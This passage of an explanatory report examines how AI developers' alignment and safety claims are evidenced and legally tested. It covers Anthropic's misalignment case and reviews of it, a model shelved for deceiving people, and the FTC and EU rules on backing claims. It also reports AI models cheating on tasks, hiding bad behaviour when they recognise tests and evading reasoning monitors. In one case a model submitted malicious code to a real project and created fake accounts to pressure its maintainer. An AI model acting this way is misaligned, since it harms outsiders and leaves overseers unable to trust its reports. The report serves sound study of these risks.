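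The trial also tested something different from what was in question for Mythos 5.2. Its participants were novices, so it bears on Anthropic's lower threshold, and its models dated from mid-2025, more than a year before Anthropic made its decision. The company had complained in February that laboratory studies in general take so long that stronger models are available before the results are. A trial with experts on a novel problem would be more relevant but much harder to run, because experts are scarce, each project takes longer, and the researchers would have to find a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

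### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Anthropic's August report also covered the risk that its models pursue goals of their own. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued for this rating in a chain of eight claims, which makes that part of the report resemble a safety case. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning unnoticed bad goals that affect a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.

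Anthropic supports the claim about pervasive misalignment with four arguments:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The company's assessment of the models' behaviour makes it unlikely.

Anthropic's overall conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four judgements behind it. That can be legitimate if the arguments are independent. Four independent arguments that each divide the odds of misalignment by three would together divide them by 81. But if Anthropic's tests cannot detect a model that hides its goals, both the assessment of the current models and the favourable experience with earlier ones would be weak evidence, because Anthropic assessed them in similar ways.

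The report acknowledges this weakness in its limitations, saying that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also discloses mistakes in training. Of these, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights repeated cases in which models were graded on their written reasoning. A model graded this way may learn to write what graders like, which makes its reasoning less useful as evidence of what it is doing.

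METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic's feedback.

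The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

These positions are consistent. A reviewer could think the campus shuttle is unlikely to kill anyone because it is slow, and still reject a safety case that overlooked wet leaves. A model's goals matter less if it cannot carry out a catastrophic plan. But each more capable model weakens this reason for agreeing that the risk is low, and makes the evidence about goals more important.

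The review also shows that a published report can give readers too favourable a view by leaving out evidence, even if every sentence in it is true. METR saw examples missing from the public version, and they led it to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR found similar gaps in Anthropic's reporting on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

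For the November work, METR had far more access but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence withheld. Readers get a useful independent opinion, but they cannot check the reasoning behind it.

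More access would not solve the lack of settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety claims when there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or only better at those benchmarks. On this view, companies should publish the underlying evidence so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be. This is a strong argument against relying on a private reviewer's verdict, though publishing some details of monitoring would also help people evade it.

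### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of test results, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

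OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is good evidence that its tests can affect a release. An outsider could not have learned this from a series of passes. A company loses revenue and publicity when it withholds a finished model, so it has little reason to invent a failure. The failure is also easier to interpret than a pass, which could mean that the model hid bad behaviour during the tests. A model that deceives people during tests will do so in at least some situations.

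Outsiders still cannot tell how strict the standard was, because they do not know how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether OpenAI set that rate before testing. Without this information, they also cannot tell how close the model came to passing or whether a competitor's released model would have failed.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Such a comparison sets a low standard if the older model was weak, as with the FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices.

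### Perplexity as a common measure

Because each developer picks its own tests, outsiders struggle to compare thresholds across companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of capability called *perplexity*. Language models first learn by *pretraining*, in which they predict the next piece of a text, or *token*, from the pieces before it. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text that they did not see in training. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its average loss and its perplexity are

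L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and perplexity = e^L

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Perplexity can be measured without human graders, and with little sampling error if the body of text is large enough. It is also a better guide to capability than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation.

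Different companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores depend on the data and on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well overall, but one company's method produces 1,000 tokens and the other's produces 800. If the first model's perplexity is 8, the second's is about 13.5, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

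Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, which can be large. In *reinforcement learning*, for example, developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems or writing code. Mowshowitz observes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress, including the shift to models that reason before answering.

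In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap using models with public weights. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies directly to these companies, and it could be too low, since a cap would give them a strong reason to put more effort into the later stages of training.

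Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. According to Cotra, both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of summer 2026. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore reward them for expanding the stage of training they had just slowed.

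Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would need an agreed measure of capability, and they would also have to show that their ability to monitor models had reached the milestone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a possible starting point. It proposes tracking how well people oversee the actions of AI agents inside a company, along with how much research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify these figures, but developers would still have to agree on how much oversight is enough to proceed with a more capable model.

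## When a regulator or court tests a safety claim

When a developer publishes a safety claim, its own staff have usually decided that the evidence is good enough. If a regulator or court tests the claim, it makes that decision instead, and the outcome can depend on what each side has to prove. In the United States, the rule that applies most directly to such claims comes from advertising law and dates to a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment.

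### A reasonable basis before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. In a 1972 case, it challenged Pfizer's claim that a product would anaesthetise the nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC concluded that a company needs a *reasonable basis* for any objective claim, meaning one that evidence could confirm or refute. Calling a product "98% accurate" is an objective claim, while calling it "the future of writing" is not. The company must have the evidence before it makes the claim. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a commentary on the case, explains that a company without this evidence breaks the law even if its claim turns out to be true.

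A company can't defend an advertising claim with a test it ran after making the claim. The signed and dated test reports that the EU AI Act requires would be useful in such a dispute because they show what the company knew and when.

If an advertisement implies a particular kind of support, such as laboratory tests, the company must have that support, according to the FTC's policy statement on the subject. Otherwise, how much evidence is enough depends on six factors, which the law firm Davis+Gilbert lists:

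- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the benefits of a truthful claim
- how easily the company could develop the evidence
- the consequences of a false claim
- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable.

For claims about health and safety, the FTC often requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Its orders typically define this as tests or studies that qualified people conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession. Neither this definition nor the six factors specify a sample size or confidence level.

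California's SB 53 excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but the FTC does not have to show that a company meant to mislead under section 5 of the FTC Act.

### What three companies advertised

The FTC has applied this rule to several AI products. In three cases, the companies' advertisements claimed far more than their evidence supported.

| Product | What the company advertised | What the evidence supported |
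|---|---|---|
| Workado's detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | 53% on general-purpose text |
| IntelliVision's facial recognition | No gender or racial bias; training on millions of faces | No adequate evidence on bias; training images of about 100,000 people |
| Evolv's weapons scanner | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items, cuts staffing costs by 70% | It missed a seven-inch knife, and a more sensitive setting gave a 50% false positive rate |

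Workado claimed that its AI-text detector was 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). The company's website said its model was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, but the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. The consumer group Truth in Advertising reports that Workado had not built the model itself and had never tested it on the marketing copy and other everyday text its customers submitted.

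Even the lower figure is ambiguous. The FTC describes 53% as the detector's accuracy, while Truth in Advertising describes 53.2% as the share of AI-written text that the detector identified. If it caught 53% of AI-written texts and never flagged human-written ones, its accuracy on an even mix of the two would be about 77%, still far below 98%. The FTC announced that its final order bars Workado from advertising accuracy without "competent and reliable evidence". Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says that the standards for such evidence are still developing but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

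Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company's claims about accuracy and bias conflicted with results from NIST's tests of facial recognition. No test could have fully supported its claim of zero bias. Suppose the software errs on 2% of men and 2% of women in a test with 1,000 of each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to +1.2 percentage points. With that result, the company could have supported a claim that it found no difference larger than about 1.2 points. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that, under the order, the company can claim a lack of bias only with "competent and reliable testing".

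Evolv's claims conflicted with one another. After an attacker used the missed knife in a stabbing in 2022, school officials made the scanner more sensitive, which led to a false positive rate of 50%, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. At that rate, a school with 1,000 unarmed students would stop about 500 of them every morning, which would be unlikely to cut staffing costs. Evolv might have been able to support a claim about detection at one setting and one about convenience at another, but a school can use only one setting at a time. Government Technology reports that the company later told customers that even a more sensitive setting would miss some knives and might require more staff.

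All three companies settled, so no court ruled on how much evidence would have been enough. None of the settlements included a fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under section 5, only for breaking an order afterwards, which makes the rule a weaker deterrent than it might seem.

### "Our most aligned model yet"

Suppose a developer announces, "Our new model is our most aligned yet." It could defend the claim as *puffery*, a vague boast that nobody takes literally. This defence would be weak if the claim appeared above a chart of test scores, because readers would take it as a summary of the chart. The FTC judges a claim by how reasonable customers understand it. If a claim has several reasonable readings, the company is responsible for each one that misleads.

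Read narrowly, the claim means that the new model misbehaves less often in tests than any of the developer's earlier models. Suppose the previous model misbehaved in 30 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one in 20. The improvement is one percentage point (95% confidence interval about −0.4 to 2.4), so the new model may be no better. With 3,000 scenarios for each model and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.2 to 1.8 points, and the developer would have decent support for a claim about those two models on those scenarios. But "yet" covers all the earlier models, so the developer would have to test the others under the same conditions too.

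Customers could also take the sentence to mean that the model pursues its developer's goals more reliably wherever people use it. The test scores are much weaker evidence for this. If the new model is better at recognising tests, the fall from 3% to 2% could reflect that ability instead of better goals.

The six factors do not settle how much evidence the broader claim needs. A regulator or court has reason to demand more evidence because a false claim could have severe consequences and customers cannot check the claim themselves. But it also has reason to demand less, because evidence about hidden goals is very difficult to develop. Asking what experts would consider reasonable does not help much either because, as Cotra argues, there is no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control.

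The developer can avoid most of this difficulty by claiming less. It needs only the test results to support a statement such as "The new model misbehaved in 2% of 3,000 test scenarios, compared with 3% for its predecessor." If the new model recognises more often than its predecessor that it is being tested, the developer should say so.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC is now examining larger companies. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, require marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*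 (2026). The agency also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

A subpoena does not establish that anyone broke the law, but the request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be considering a case about unsupported claims. To bring one, it would need to know what a company told customers and what evidence the company had at the time. For example, an incident report from June could show that the company lacked a reasonable basis for a reassuring statement in July. If the documents do not show who had read the report, testimony can help establish that.

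### Lawsuits over safety claims and development

The California Attorney General's suit over the Hugging Face hack relies on a similar comparison. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them constantly, but learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. It also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

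The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. The delay is better evidence against a claim of constant monitoring, because even one attack that nobody noticed for days contradicts it. Claims about what a company does are generally easier to disprove than claims about a model's goals.

California law lets the Attorney General and other public prosecutors, but not private plaintiffs, demand the evidence behind an advertising claim. In a 2003 case about homeopathic remedies, a state appeals court held that a private plaintiff must prove the claim is false or misleading and can't win just by pointing out that the company has no evidence for it.

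A private suit from November 2026 avoids this problem by challenging the development of AI models instead of the advertising. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful and unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones. According to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the nonprofits list five practices they consider unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

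Much of the evidence in these cases comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% risk that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss Amodei's estimate as uninformed, but it is a personal judgement about AI in general, not a measured failure rate for Claude. The incidents in the complaint are more specific evidence, including one in which an AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

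The nonprofits must prove that the practices are unlawful or unfair, and that they themselves lost money or property because of those practices. Showing that AI is dangerous is not enough. If they won mainly because of the executives' warnings, other companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing such warnings, and the public would know less about the risks.

Eight U.S. states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's safety, and some of them want to shift the burden of proof to the company. They seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court that granted this would have to decide what counts as a demonstration, which none of the laws covered so far in this report defines.

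*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. To get a temporary injunction like this one, a plaintiff normally has to show a substantial likelihood of winning and irreparable harm before a full trial. The request was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI had meanwhile paused training its most capable models. The request may therefore have affected development without a ruling.

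### What European authorities can demand

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. *Market surveillance authorities*, which check products already on sale, can demand the technical file and full access to the training, validation and test data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests and checks based on the data and documents have not been enough. General EU rules on product checks also let them inspect premises without notice and buy products under a false identity.

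An authority could therefore buy the CV-screening tool as an ordinary customer and run its own sample of applications through it. The results would be better evidence than the provider's test report, because the provider could not choose the applicants or prepare a special version. But authorities cannot enforce the high-risk requirements until December 2027, when those requirements start to apply.

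A provider that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. One that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A small provider with a turnover of €20 million would therefore face up to €600,000 for breaching its main duties and up to €200,000 for misleading the authority about it. A provider might risk the smaller fine to hide a breach, but an authority that discovered the deception could also punish the breach itself.

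EU law on consumer advertising has a rule much like the American one. Courts and authorities can require a company to provide evidence for its factual claims, and can treat the claims as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, so a company can be liable for an AI system even if it sells no hardware. Each EU member state must write the directive into its national law.

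A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product and whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. Advertising a model as exceptionally safe may therefore raise the level of safety a court expects of it.

The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Because the manufacturer usually has most of the evidence, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It must also presume that the product was defective if:

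- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

A further presumption applies when a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, especially because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

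Suppose the company with the campus shuttle puts it into service in an EU state in 2027, and the shuttle breaks a pedestrian's wrist. If the shuttle slid on wet leaves, the pedestrian could ask for the brake tests and see that the company tested only on dry roads. With that evidence, they might not need a presumption. If the shuttle never braked, nobody may be able to explain why its neural network failed to detect the pedestrian, and the presumption for complicated products could decide the case.

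The company might reply that its shuttle detected pedestrians in all 3,000 test encounters. That is good evidence about the average miss rate, but the court has to decide what happened in one encounter. A log showing that the shuttle detected the pedestrian in time and started to brake would be much more useful. If the law required logs, a company that kept none could gain little from their absence, because breaking such a requirement can itself lead to a presumption of defect.

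A manufacturer can also avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though states may limit this defence. An AI developer might argue that no existing method can detect a model that hides its goals. An English court rejected a similar argument in 2001 under the previous directive, in a case over blood infected with hepatitis C. At first no test could identify the infected bags, but doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, and the judge held that the defence does not cover known risks. Courts in EU states need not follow that judgment, but if they did, developers that have published warnings about hidden misalignment would find the defence hard to use.

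The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It would not help a rejected job applicant either, because it does not cover the loss of a job opportunity. The applicant could use EU equality law, which requires an employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant establishes facts that suggest it. A miss rate of 60% for people with career breaks, many of them women, might be such a fact, but the applicant would first have to find out about it.

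### Who must prove what

| Dispute | Who must prove what | To what degree |
|---|---|---|
| FTC case about an unsupported claim | The company identifies the evidence it relied on; the FTC proves that it was inadequate | More likely than not |
| Private suit under California's Unfair Competition Law | The plaintiff proves that the practice is unlawful, unfair or misleading | More likely than not |
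| EU check of a high-risk system | The provider demonstrates that it complies | The AI Act sets no degree |
| EU product liability claim | The injured person proves damage, defect and causal link | National law decides; a German judge, for example, must be convinced |
| The same claim once a presumption applies | The manufacturer disproves what the court presumed | National law decides |

These degrees of proof apply to the disputed statement, not to the system's failure rate. The FTC could win a case against a company whose detector is right 97% of the time if the company had advertised 99%. An injured person could lose a case over a much worse product if they failed to show that the product caused their injury.

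### Does following a standard protect a defendant?

A company that followed a recognised standard will say so in court, but how much this helps varies. Under US advertising law, following a standard can suggest that experts would accept the company's test methods, but the claim must still match the results. In EU market surveillance, following a cited harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. An authority can still order a provider to deal with a system that complies with the AI Act but endangers people.

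Compliance gives less protection in product liability. Following mandatory safety requirements creates no presumption that a product is safe, although breaking one can create a presumption that it is defective. The directive exempts a manufacturer whose product is defective because the law required it to be made that way. This exemption rarely helps a company that followed a voluntary standard, since it could have chosen a safer design.

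American courts have long been wary of letting an industry set its own standard of care. In 1928, two tugs without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer whose tests were weak, even if its competitors' tests were no better.

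One argument for giving companies more protection is that they have less reason to pay for following a standard if it brings no advantage in court. They also cannot know in advance what a judge will consider enough. US medical device law offers a compromise, giving manufacturers more protection when the FDA has examined the safety evidence more thoroughly. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a device blocks many injury claims under state law. In 1996, it had refused similar protection to a device cleared through the 510(k) route, where the FDA mainly compares a device with an older one. A provider that sets its own risk criteria under a European standard and then judges its own results has had no such outside review, so a court has little reason to treat its compliance as proof of safety.

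## What this means for claims that a model is aligned

A court deciding whether a model is aligned would first have to establish what the developer was claiming, because "our model is aligned" can mean at least three things.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| A measured rate of misconduct | "Our agent cheated in 0.8% of test runs" | A test with enough varied cases, or a sample of real use |
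| Good conduct in new situations | "Our agent will respect its limits on tasks nobody has tried" | Tests unlike anything in training, and monitoring in use |
| No hidden goal | "Our agent is not just behaving well because it is being tested" | Tests it cannot recognise, audits known to catch models with hidden goals, and evidence from its internal computations |

A rate describes observed conduct, so the usual statistics apply. The other two claims go beyond the observations, and a developer can have excellent evidence of a low rate but almost none that its model has no hidden goal.

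### What a cheating rate establishes

In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests of AI models. It includes a benchmark for *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

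OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

These results are good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence about models with similar scores. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% has its own margin of error, so either model might be the one that cheats less.

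An average also doesn't show which scenarios the agent cheats in. An agent that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of the runs of each scenario. The average doesn't show how the agent would behave in a scenario that wasn't tested, either.

Other measurements cover different tasks and give different figures. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in cybersecurity tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. Agents in real sessions have no test to recognise, but somebody still has to detect the misconduct. NIST warns that its own cheating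 figures show what its detection tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model.

A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a low cheating rate on a named test. To claim on that basis that its model is aligned, it would have to explain why the rate is low.

### A model that called an attack harmful and still attacked

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment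 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

During the exercise, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack by replaying the situation with simulated tools. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

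After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the summary included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between the models' answers and their actions in only three models.

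A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of how it will act during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to difficult work, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

An alignment claim can fail even if the model has no secret plan and no goal beyond the one its user assigned. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely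 motive was finishing the task.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a clear target and outsiders the model had no permission to attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
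| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did attack. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is what a developer would hope for. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion rather than from better alignment.

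### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, also appears in developers' own system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the card, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported few other changes in its alignment tests, but the same score may not mean the same thing if the model is more aware of being tested.

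Nobody can measure evaluation awareness directly, and the two usual methods can give very different results. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. Reading the reasoning misses anything the model does not write down, while asking about the purpose may prompt a suspicion the model did not have during the task.

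A model can also notice that it is in a simulation without suspecting that its alignment is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. This could make a test look worse than real use, because a model might do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. If a model behaves better because it suspects an alignment test, the results will look better than real use. GPT-6 Astra's 32% could therefore be too high as an estimate of real use, and Opus 5.5's 0% could be too low.

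A developer should not dismiss bad behaviour just because the model believed it was in a simulation, since that belief can be wrong. For example, Mythos 5's output described a real maintainer as part of a simulation.

### How much a clean record proves

*Bayes' rule* gives the effect of a test record on the odds that a model is aligned:

odds after the tests = odds before × P(record if aligned) / P(record if misaligned)

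The fraction on the right measures how strongly the record favours alignment. If an aligned and a misaligned model are equally likely to produce the record, the fraction is 1 and the developer has learned nothing from the tests about whether the model is aligned.

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of its developer's alignment tests. Assume for simplicity that an aligned model always does so. A misaligned model recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those. In the other 1%, it misbehaves one time in a hundred. Its chance of failing any one test is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and its chance of passing them all is

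0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The clean record therefore favours alignment by a factor of only about 1.35 (1 / 0.74). A developer who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was misaligned should still see a 7.6% chance.

If the misaligned model never recognised a test, it would pass all 3,000 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, so passing them all would almost rule out this kind of misalignment. The next table shows how quickly the evidence weakens between these extremes.

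| Share of tests the misaligned model recognises | Chance that it passes all 3,000 | Factor in favour of alignment | Suspicion left, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 10⁻¹³ | over 10 trillion | practically none |
| 50% | about 3 in 10 million | about 3.4 million | about 1 in 30 million |
| 90% | 5% | 20 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 74% | 1.35 | 7.6% |
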